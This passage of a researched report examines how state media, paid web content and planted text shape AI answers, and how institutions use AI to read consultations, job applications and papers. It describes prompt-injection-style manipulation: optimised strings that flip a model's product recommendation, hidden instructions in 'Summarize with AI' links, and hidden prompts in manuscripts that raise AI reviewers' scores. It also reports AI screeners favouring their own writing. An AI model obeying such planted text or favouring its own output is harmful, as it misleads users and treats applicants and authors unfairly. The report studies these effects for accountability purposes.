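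Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

State media can also influence an answer when a model retrieves their articles. Researchers gave four models 720 questions about who owns disputed territories such as Crimea, along with state media articles about them. Russian outlets, for example, wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it. When the question was in a country's language and the articles came only from that country, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments usually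 publish for foreigners.

Mixing articles from all the rival claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least often with Wikipedia, which the study used as its standard of accuracy. The models tested are old, and a real search would seldom return only state media. But the Latvian audit found that searches for questions in Russian can still return a good deal of it.

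### Why free countries can look worse

Censorship affects models through what is missing as well as through what the state publishes. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the 117 survey questions behind the World Press Freedom Index, for each of 180 countries. All six tended to rate press freedom lower than the index's experts did. DeepSeek came closest, but still rated 71% of countries too low.

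The models underrated the freest countries most. For every 10 points higher a country scored on the index, the models' ratings were about 2.5 points further below the experts'. Two countries that experts place 60 points apart would be about 45 points apart in the models' ratings.

Loaiza and colleagues think this happens because journalists in free countries can report on threats to the press, while many such reports never appear in countries that control it. Models' training data therefore contains more criticism of the free countries. This explanation fits the argument about state media, but the researchers didn't test it. Another possible explanation is that unsure raters tend to give middling scores, which lowers high scores and raises low ones. Combined with a general pessimism about the press, this would produce much the same result.

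Five of the six models also rated their makers' home countries better than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek put China nearly 20 points above the experts' score. Training data or the company's tuning could explain the gap.

### Could something else explain the differences between languages?

In the training experiment, scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, which is hard to explain if models answer more favourably in Chinese only because Chinese speakers think better of China's government than English speakers do. People in free countries presumably like their countries too, yet answers in their languages were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. But propaganda also affects what people believe and what they dare to write, so no study can fully separate public opinion from state control.

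Language also changes answers on subjects that have little to do with national leaders. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, in 16 languages. Each model wrote a case for, a case against and some neutral passages on each topic, and the study measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did, but the exact wording of the request mattered far more than either.

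Amayuelas and colleagues found that these differences matched the cultural values of each language's speakers no better than chance. This is evidence against the idea that models just repeat what a population thinks. But it also means that a difference between a model's answers in two languages is, on its own, weak evidence of state control.

Translation could account for some of the gap. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a translated question may differ slightly in meaning, so a model may be answering a different question. For this to explain the 37-country result, translation errors would have to favor governments more in countries with less press freedom, which seems unlikely.

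Switzerland is a useful comparison because its press is free in every national language. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), language barely affected how GPT-5.4 and Claude answered questions about Swiss politics. It did affect Mistral's and Llama's answers, but the differences didn't match the real political divide between the language groups. So weaker models can give different answers in different languages even where no government controls the press.

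Patriotism may also make AI answers differ between languages, even without censorship. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models asked about disputed Aegean islands in Turkish or Greek may rely on documents that side with Turkey or Greece, respectively.

A company's tuning can affect the slant of an answer more than the language of the question does. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both languages. A company could also use tuning to remove the differences between answers in different languages, or translate every question into English before answering it. Someone asking in Vietnamese would then get whatever slant the English text has.

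English isn't neutral either. The United States has more state media pages in the English part of the 136-country dataset than any other government, 15.7 million compared with Russia's 8.3 million, and private companies own most large American news outlets. An answer that is more favorable than the English one isn't necessarily wrong, because the English one may be too critical.

Democratic institutions can influence models in the same way. In a smaller test using questions about national vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also shape answers in their countries' languages. But critics in a free country can publish too, and models will also learn from them.

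### Who is most exposed?

People are most exposed to this influence when they ask in a language spoken mainly in one country with a controlled press, such as Turkmen or Vietnamese. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language scarce in training data.

Switching chatbots probably wouldn't help these users much, because models from several companies show the same pattern. Asking in English would help more, but many can't, and few would have reason to try. Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the paper, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A Vietnamese reader who knows who owns the party newspaper still can't tell which sentences in a chatbot's answer came from it.

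Web search may correct some of the slant, and chatbots debunked most of the false stories in the test Huo describes. But a flattering description of a president may contain no false claim to debunk, and a search in a language with few speakers may mostly return articles from the same state outlets.

Governments have little control over this kind of influence, because they can't choose which articles an AI company keeps. But they now have a reason to keep state media free to read and open to crawlers.

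None of the studies compares AI answers with what people would otherwise have read. A Turkmen answer that is more favorable to the president than the English one may still be more critical than anything in a Turkmen newspaper, in which case the chatbot would weaken the government's control over information at home. The government benefits more clearly when speakers of the language abroad get these answers, because they can already read a free press. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so many of the people who get their Chinese-language answers probably live in places China doesn't censor.

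## What can companies and campaigns buy by writing for AI search?

A government that scripts its newspapers gets some influence over AI answers as a by-product. Companies and political campaigns can try to buy influence through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI answers mention or cite it. For example, a company that sells a rival weedkiller might want ChatGPT to name its product whenever someone asks for an alternative to Roundup.

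### What the service consists of

Some tactics add statistics, quotations and named sources to the client's own page, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining GEO*. Others aim for reviews, news coverage and listings on outside sites that AI systems often read. Still others are technical, such as making sure the client's site lets AI companies' crawlers in.

In *Position*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inferred how four GEO firms work from their websites and blogs. A firm uses a language model to generate the many questions people might ask about, say, moisturisers, and to write text that matches each one. It posts the text on the client's site and on platforms such as Reddit, depending on which sites each chatbot tends to cite. Then it keeps asking the chatbots the questions and adjusts the text according to how often the brand appears.

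A citation depends on three steps, which Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, combines in a formula:

chance of a citation = chance that the system searches × chance that the search finds the page × chance that the answer cites the page once found

In one audit that Martinez describes, ChatGPT searched the web only 42.2% of the time. If the search finds a client's page one time in ten, and the answer then cites it half the time, about 2% of answers would cite the page (0.422 × 0.1 × 0.5). An edit that makes ChatGPT 40% more likely to cite the page once the search has found it would raise that share to only about 3%.

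Most experiments test only the last step, because the researchers give the page to the AI system themselves.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* (2023). For each question, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer with citations from the top five Google results. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

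Their main measure was the share of the answer's words that came with a citation to the page, with less weight for later sentences:

visibility = sum of (words in each sentence citing the page × e^(−sentence's position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts about twice as much toward a page's score as a last sentence of the same length. The researchers scaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100. Pages averaged 19.3 before editing and 27.2 after the model added quotations, a gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised the average to 25.2. Stuffing the page with keywords from the question, an old search trick, lowered it to 17.7.

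So the famous 40% gain is about eight percentage points of one answer, taken from the other four pages. It doesn't mean 40% more readers, and Martinez rejects the figure as a general claim about GEO. The experiment also had no strong safeguard against invented facts. In one example, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots at work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

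Later studies disagree about how well such edits work. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports an average gain of 36% from a rewriting model trained on rules about what AI systems prefer. That test, too, used pages supplied in advance.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting a page for AI search had almost no benefit. They tested nine kinds of rewrite on more than 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and general topics, and measured how much earlier the answer cited the page. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of rewrite and subject produced a statistically significant gain, all of them involving products, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

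Among changes to the text, adding a summary to the top of shop product descriptions produced the largest average gain, about a third of a place. Moving a product to the top of the list that the model read raised it by 2.77 places. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in the 2023 experiment, made the model cite pages on debate questions 0.8 places later.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict to the teams' different measures, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier in the text. Both teams used models that are now old.

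### Can a rewrite make a chatbot prefer a product?

The largest early effects came from text aimed at the model instead of the shopper. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), adding an optimised string of text to a product's page turned a product the model hadn't recommended into its top choice. Martinez describes a later test on commercial systems in which manipulative text raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%.

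*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with readable text and no hidden characters. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, with identical specifications and prices within 0.2% of a base price. One version had the original description and reviews, and they used a different GEO method to produce each of the other five. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok links to all six pages and asked them to rank the products. They gave Claude the same text without web access.

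If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The table shows how often four of the six versions came first.

| Version | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Statistics added | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| E-GEO, which uses rewriting instructions tuned for shopping | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% |
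| CORE, which revises text repeatedly using a model's rankings | 76.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 2.6% |

CORE easily won on the three chatbots and came last on average with Claude. The experiment doesn't explain why, but a seller who tunes a page for ChatGPT could evidently do worse elsewhere.

The test favoured CORE. Some of the researchers had helped develop it, and they used ChatGPT's rankings of the same products to improve CORE's text before the final test. The GEO methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest seller can't do. The versions competed only with one another, so the test doesn't show whether CORE would help a weak product beat a better one.

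CORE's lead also depended on how the researchers presented the pages. With equal prices and shuffled links, it came first on Gemini 82.5% of the time, but in two fixed orders it came first only 24% and 29% of the time. When ChatGPT started from the brand's main page and had to open the products itself, CORE's share fell from 76.3% to 46.3%.

### Getting a page found

A real seller also has to get the page into the search results that the model reads. *What Drives AI Citations?* followed 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days, and its results cast doubt on much of the usual advice. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions, for example, had 18% more citations than pages without one. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared pages on the same website. The blocks look effective because the most-cited websites tend to use them.

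Summary boxes, author details and machine-readable labels were no better. But pages got more citations if their titles or paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked. Even so, page features explained only 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same site, compared with 32% for how often its search returned each page and how high it ranked the page.

Rewriting a page for AI search can make it harder to find. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that included a search through 171,003 documents. In that test, optimising the main text of pages reduced final citations by about 6% because the rewritten pages did worse in the search.

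### What clients pay for, and how they judge it

Monitoring is cheap. Rijo reports that the software company HubSpot charges $50 a month for a tool that tracks how a brand appears in AI answers. The size of the industry is harder to establish. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited a market of more than $80 billion when it promoted GEO in 2025, but that figure was for ordinary search engine optimisation (SEO). Wen and colleagues point to funding rounds worth millions of dollars, which are better evidence of investors' hopes than of clients' spending.

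Companies that sell GEO also tend to sell the measurements of its success. They usually choose a fixed set of questions, put them to several chatbots, and count how often the client's brand appears. But the answers vary a great deal. In one 45-day audit that Martinez describes, the sources for repeated questions overlapped by only about 34–42% from day to day. A client who checks once before and once after a campaign may therefore see a change that the campaign didn't cause.

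The number of sources cited per answer also differs widely between studies. The marketing company Semrush found 15.4 for ChatGPT and 3.3 for Gemini, according to Rijo. *What Drives AI Citations?* found only 2.0 pages for ChatGPT and 10.1 for Gemini. Both could be right, because the second study used small models through the companies' programming interfaces and asked only about two markets.

Growth in chatbot use can also make a campaign look successful. In one study Martinez describes, a website's visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after some pages were optimised, but visits to the untouched pages rose 3.5-fold over the same period. The study estimated that optimisation multiplied visits by 1.82, but a check using a made-up start date suggested that the effect could be due to chance. None of the 45 studies in the survey showed that optimisation had a lasting effect, across several AI systems,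 on whether people found or clicked on a page.

### Israel's contract for "GPT framing"

The Israeli government has paid for political content written partly for AI. Its contractor is Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Sludge (2025) reports that the firm registered as a foreign agent in the United States on 18 September 2025, for a $6 million contract that ran to the end of the year. The money came through the communications company Havas.

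Responsible Statecraft quotes the contract's promise of "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract also required at least 50 million impressions a month and said at least 80% of the content should suit Gen Z audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. The $6 million therefore paid for a broad media campaign that included the AI work as only one part.

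Clock Tower X has since set up at least 11 websites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. One covers Israeli technology, two present themselves as fact-checkers, and another criticises Iran. The sites published hundreds of pages of articles in the weeks after Israel and the United States first struck Iran. Each looks independent at first glance but carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it for Israel.

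Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots. He said the sites correct false claims by Iran and that his filings disclose the work. Poulson reports in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that the firm has filed roughly 100 documents since September 2025. The latest contract the Washington Examiner reviewed provided another $6 million, plus $3 million for advertising.

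The filings show what Israel bought, but there is little sign that the AI part worked. The newspaper's reporters tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites and couldn't. This is weak evidence that it failed, because they don't say how many questions they asked, and a chatbot's answers could reflect a site's framing without citing it.

The failure is still unsurprising given the research. None of the rewrites Puerto and colleagues tested gave a significant gain on news or debate questions, and thousands of established pages already cover Israel and Iran. The new sites would have a better chance in data voids, where Russian propaganda also does better.

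If it did work, people who read only a chatbot's summary might never see the sites' statement about who is behind them.

### Famous brands or small sites?

Aggarwal and colleagues hoped GEO would help small businesses. When they added citations to all five pages at once, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. But doubling a small share of an answer takes fewer words than doubling a large one, and a page that ranks fifth on Google is already well ahead of most small sites.

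That advantage would also shrink as competitors copied the technique. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain for each product fell steadily as more of the ten competing products used the same rewrite, and approached zero when all ten did.

Competitors can't easily copy a brand's reputation. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that 46% of the brands ChatGPT mentioned unprompted weren't named on any page it cited. But fame helps only if the model has learned something good about the brand. The researchers gave the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini profiles of five products, with the brand names either hidden or visible. When the names were visible, ChatGPT's model put Google Fiber in its top three 12 percentage points more often, and Spectrum, a big American cable company, 33 points less often.

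Most small companies struggle to get mentioned at all. A study that Martinez describes found that ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of 112 startups when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about their kind of product. Coverage on other websites may help. The odds of ChatGPT naming a small software vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited an outside page that mentioned the vendor. For large internet providers, the odds were only about four times as high.

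These are correlations, and a better product may get both the coverage and the recommendation. But they suggest a small firm should spend its money on ordinary publicity before it pays anyone to rewrite its website. Large companies can afford more publicity, so GEO probably favours them in most consumer markets. A small firm has a better chance in a specialised market where the models have little information about any of its competitors.

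### How different is this from search optimisation?

Sceptics can fairly argue that little has changed. Google's AI features rely on its ordinary search rankings, and the best-supported advice is still to write a relevant page that search systems can find. Companies have also filled the web with promotional text for decades.

But a good position on Google doesn't guarantee a place in AI answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved and 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches, even though Gemini searches through Google. The gap is smaller for AI Overviews. An audit that Martinez describes found that 53% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were outside Google's ordinary top ten.

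Wen and colleagues worry more about disclosure. AI companies label the advertisements they sell, but nothing marks a recommendation that began as text a client paid to have posted on Reddit. Ordinary search engines don't label optimised pages either, but a reader who clicks on one can see whose site it is.

AI companies act against some manipulation. In 2026 Microsoft reported that "Summarize with AI" links on some websites contained hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases where Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make such cases rarer. Researchers have also built a filter that compares retrieved pages with one another, and Martinez reports that it cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%.

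Subtler promotion is harder to catch. Kong and colleagues used an automatic checker to flag descriptions containing numbers that the product's specifications didn't support. It flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics but only one of CORE's 80. When the researchers moved the flagged products to the bottom of ChatGPT's rankings, CORE's share of first places rose from 82.5% to 86.3%, because some of its competitors had been moved down. A company could filter out promotional language more aggressively, but Martinez warns that this might penalise small firms that describe what they sell honestly.

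## Who gains when officials, employers and reviewers let AI read documents?

People who answer a public consultation, apply for a job or submit a research paper know that an institution will receive their text, whereas a company that writes for AI search can't be sure the search will find its page. Increasingly, an AI system reads these submissions first. Far fewer people see its output than see an AI Overview, but one of them may be the official, manager or editor who makes the decision.

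### How Consult sorts the public's views

The UK government holds about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help read them, and its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the process. Software first looks for common themes in the responses to each question. The officials running the consultation review the list and add, reword or remove themes. A language model then assigns the approved themes to each response, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

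The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which covered non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Department for Work and Pensions used it for a consultation on disability benefits, and an independent commission used it on more than 50,000 responses about the water industry. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that sorting the water responses took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The commission's review informed the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

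The Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute. It has analysed 200,000 responses, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The published cases are few compared with 600 consultations a year, but some are very large.

### Does it agree with human readers?

The evaluations score agreement with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

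F1 = 2 × themes both chose ÷ (themes Consult chose + themes the reviewer chose)

If Consult assigns two themes to a response and a reviewer assigns the same two plus a third, the agreement score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. In the Scottish consultation, Consult averaged 0.76 and ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026, *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*).

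In the larger disability benefits test, 125 people checked 87,738 responses. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and the average F1 was 0.816. When two reviewers checked the same response, they chose identical themes only 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. The Incubator for AI concludes that reviewers' themes match Consult's more closely than they match each other's.

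This comparison is biased in Consult's favor, because every reviewer started from its answer and edited it. When two people edit the same draft separately, their versions usually differ more from each other than either does from the draft. The reviewers also worked fast, spending a median of 19 seconds on each response.

The transport department also tested its tool against human analysts who hadn't seen the AI's answers. The tool found 75% of the analysts' themes, and its F1 score for assigning themes was 0.75. When reviewers started from the tool's output, the figures rose to 90% and 0.93. Newer models and different consultations may explain part of the rise, but some of it probably comes from reviewers accepting the tool's answers.

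Another problem with the water commission's figures is that Consult had two chances to match a human group, while each human group had only one chance to match the other. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of the two human groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. A third human group that independently matched each of the others 55% of the time would match at least one of them about 80% of the time.

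Even so, these tools seem to assign themes about as consistently as people do. On the questions where the transport department could compare the two, its tool generally agreed with human analysts at least as well as the analysts agreed with one another.

### What a count of themes leaves out

Reviewers in the disability benefits test marked 4.5% of responses as making a point that no listed theme covered. At that rate, the count would miss a point made in about 3,200 of the 70,738 responses in the main round, though the Incubator for AI reasonably takes the figure as a sign that the list missed nothing common. The test of Consult's theme rankings also left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses.

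Consult was about equally accurate for people who said they had a disability and people who said they didn't, and the transport department found no systematic differences between the demographic groups it tested. But equal accuracy doesn't protect a small group's interests. If wheelchair users are 2% of respondents to a question about a railway station, and all of them, and no one else, describe the same barrier, an accurate count will show that 2% of respondents mentioned it.

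A count also ignores the strength of people's reasons. A response that mentions cost in passing and one that includes a detailed budget each add one to the same theme. The Department for Transport acknowledges that people who answer consultations don't represent the public, and that a common theme isn't necessarily more important to a decision than a rare one. In its guidance, it favours phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. Its tool also looks for rare but useful points, called "golden insights", which officials review and can drop.

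### A thousand responses

Suppose a government proposes to ban glyphosate in public places and gets 1,000 responses. A trade group helped its supporters use AI to write 600 of them, which all argue in different words that the ban would cost councils too much. Another 395 make ten other common points. The last five come from specialists, who explain that the draft would accidentally ban a treatment for Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant. The government wants to keep that treatment, so it would have to rewrite the ban.

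| | Summary by frequency | Summary by novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to councils | First, with 60% of responses | One entry |
| Ten other points | About 4% of responses each | Ten entries |
| Knotweed | 0.5% of responses, probably under "other" | One entry |
| Easiest way to manipulate it | Send more letters | Put an unusual point in each letter |

Removing the campaign letters would still leave the objection in only five of the remaining 400 responses, or 1.25%. Officials would also struggle to identify the 600 letters because AI has worded each one differently, whereas copies of a template are easy to spot. And the senders may sincerely oppose the ban, so a minister has good reason to want to know how many do.

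In a real consultation, a list of novel points would include many that are wrong or irrelevant, and someone who knows the subject would have to pick out the one about knotweed. The safest summary would list both the common points and the novel ones.

Human analysts might easily miss the objection too, because they often draw up their themes from a sample. The transport department's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. A random sample of 100 would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the five specialists, and a sample of 200 would have a 67% chance. AI can read all 1,000 responses, so it could find the objection more reliably than people if officials ask it to look for rare points.

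### Do AI screeners prefer AI-written applications?

In hiring, applicants and employers often both use AI. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, cite a survey in which most job seekers said they used AI to prepare their applications. The researchers say employers increasingly screen applications with language models, but give no figure for how many do.

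The best-known evidence that AI readers prefer AI writing is *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a *PNAS* study that didn't involve job applications. It showed models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by AI, and asked which item they would choose. The table shows how often models and people chose the description written by GPT-4.

| Item | Models | People |
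|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Only 13 people acted as judges, so the human figures are rough. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people must pay for a good AI model or be at a disadvantage when another AI reads their work.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the *PNAS* data and found no clear sign that each model prefers its own writing, a preference that would also force applicants to guess which model an employer used. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

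Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) seem to disagree in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 résumés written by people, had each model rewrite the opening summary, and then had it choose between its own version and the original. After adjusting for writing quality, they found that the larger models had a bias of 67–82% towards their own versions. This bias is the difference between the probabilities of choosing each version, so at 82% a model would choose its own version 91% of the time and the human version 9%. In simulated hiring, the models were 23–60% more likely to shortlist candidates whose summaries they had written.

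But a model that prefers its own text to a person's may favor AI writing in general. When Xu and colleagues had models choose between their own summaries and another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. A simple instruction to ignore who wrote the text also reduced the bias, from 79% to 30% for Llama, though only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o.

The effect is smaller when the AI reads more than a short summary. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them out of 10. When the scoring models were given only the letter, the top writing model scored 0.45 points above average. When they were also given the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model they had used.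 Ordinary variation in the scores displaced about two more.

The letters that did worst came from small models that people can run free on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues see this as a penalty on poorer applicants, but that may overstate it, since anyone can use the free version of a leading chatbot. The researchers expect people who use no AI to lose more. An interview may expose a weak candidate who sent a polished letter, but a strong candidate whom the AI screens out will probably never learn why.

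AI writing can also hurt good applicants by making all applications look alike. Galdin and Silbert's study of the website Freelancer.com, cited by Pagan and colleagues, found that clients hired high-ability workers 19% less often once written applications no longer showed who was good.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Before a journal or conference accepts a research paper, other researchers review it, and many now use AI to help. According to AI Productivity, a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers found that more than half of researchers had done so. AI Productivity also reports an estimate that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Another conference, AAAI-26, officially gave every paper an AI review without a score, alongside the human reviews.

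In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that some authors had hidden text in their papers telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Some authors said they were trying to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because catching such reviewers doesn't require asking for praise.

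Research that Lin cites found that hidden text could raise a paper's average score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden text had no effect when the user had asked the AI for criticism. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that hidden text sways some models much more easily than others. Screening for hidden text won't solve the whole problem, since *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) shows that ordinary, visible changes to a paper's presentation can also sway AI reviewers.

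In July 2025, Lin found that Elsevier banned reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. The machine-learning conference ICML set two policies for 2026, one banning AI and the other letting reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews.

ICML then enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each paper for any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). This exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had broken the rule. The method mainly catches people who paste a paper into a chatbot and copy out the answer, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

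Honest authors can also lose out. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers didn't penalise papers for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them penalised papers with a disclosure that AI had done all the work. If a conference relies on such reviews, an author who hides that AI did all the work has an advantage over one who admits it.

### Who controls the summary?

AI lets anyone write a distinctive letter to the government in a minute, but organised groups benefit most because they already have mailing lists and staff who watch for consultations. They gain much less if officials group similar arguments.

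The officials who run a consultation have more control over it than anyone who responds to it. They approve the themes, can remove ones they consider unimportant, and decide whether the summary reports common points, rare ones or both. Officials made similar choices when people did all the reading, but an AI tool applies them to every response within hours. The Incubator for AI has published Consult's code, so outsiders can examine the tool, but they can't tell from the code which themes officials removed from a particular consultation.

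People also can't avoid an institution's AI reader as easily as they can stop using a chatbot. A job applicant can try another employer, although that employer may use the same screening model. Someone affected by a new law can't send their objection to a different government.

AI companies also have some influence. The transport department used Google's Gemini models in the first version of its tool, and had to rewrite and retest its instructions whenever it changed models.

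The best argument for AI reading is that many institutions lack the time and money to read everything themselves. The transport department estimates that its AI tool saves 50–70% of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, and says its analysts sometimes read only a sample of the responses to large ones. An imperfect AI reader is an improvement for people whose responses would have been left out of that sample.

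## How could what AI reads be kept trustworthy, and who would decide?

A government that runs a consultation can ask who sent each letter, but an AI system reading the web often has only a page's address and text to go on, and a planted page can look much like a genuine one. Input integrity is the trustworthiness of the material an AI system reads, including where it comes from, whether it was altered, and whether someone planted it. The proposals to protect input integrity apply at four points, and each gives someone a decision to make.

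| Point of protection | Proposals | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Filters for shared archives, public summaries of training content | Archive operators, AI companies, regulators |
| During a search | Blocklists, source ratings, warnings, money for reporting | Governments, rating firms, search companies, funders |
| On the page | Signed records of origin | Publishers and the organisations that issue certificates |
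| After the answer | Citation duties, outside audits, incident reports | Regulators and the researchers they approve |

### Cleaning the training data

Because Common Crawl's archive is public, anyone can search it for planted pages, as the Atlantic Council's lab did for the Pravda network. Removing these pages would protect every company that downloads the archive. But Common Crawl can't easily edit its old files, so in practice each developer filters its own copy.

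Those filters can do a lot of damage without anyone noticing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues, examined the one Google used to build C4, a training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The filter dropped every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. The researchers estimated that it removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6% of those in white American English. The people who wrote the pages had no way to object, because nobody told them. If Common Crawl itself had applied the list, the same mistake would have reached every model built on the archive.

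The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model sold in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name the large public datasets they used, identify their crawlers and when they collected pages, and list the top 10% of the website domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer domains. Developers must also describe their use of licensed data, users' conversations and text generated by other models, but only in general terms.

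The list of domains would be the most useful part for anyone looking for propaganda. A large network might show up on it, but a small planted site probably wouldn't, and the list wouldn't reveal copies of that site's articles on other websites. A reader also couldn't find out whether a model had been trained on the ghostwritten Roundup review, since the template asks for domains, not individual works. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group Open Future complains that the Commission settled for broad ranges where it had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets.

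The larger gap is that the summary doesn't have to cover pages that a system fetches when someone asks a question. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that these pages may strongly influence the answer, but it leaves their disclosure voluntary because the law refers only to training. In most documented cases where planted pages succeeded, the system had fetched them this way.

Compliance started slowly. In March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press). The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that tracks the summaries, had found 39 by early August and 80 by early December. It believes another 46 models need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and several versions of Gemini. The lab grades the summaries with a method from *Quality Assessment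 of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the small French company Pleias gets an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and most of Anthropic's models get a C and a D+. The companies whose models people use most have therefore disclosed the least that is useful. (Pleias's grade does show that a developer can fill in the form properly.)

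The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so an outsider can't check how many Pravda pages might be in a model's training data. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

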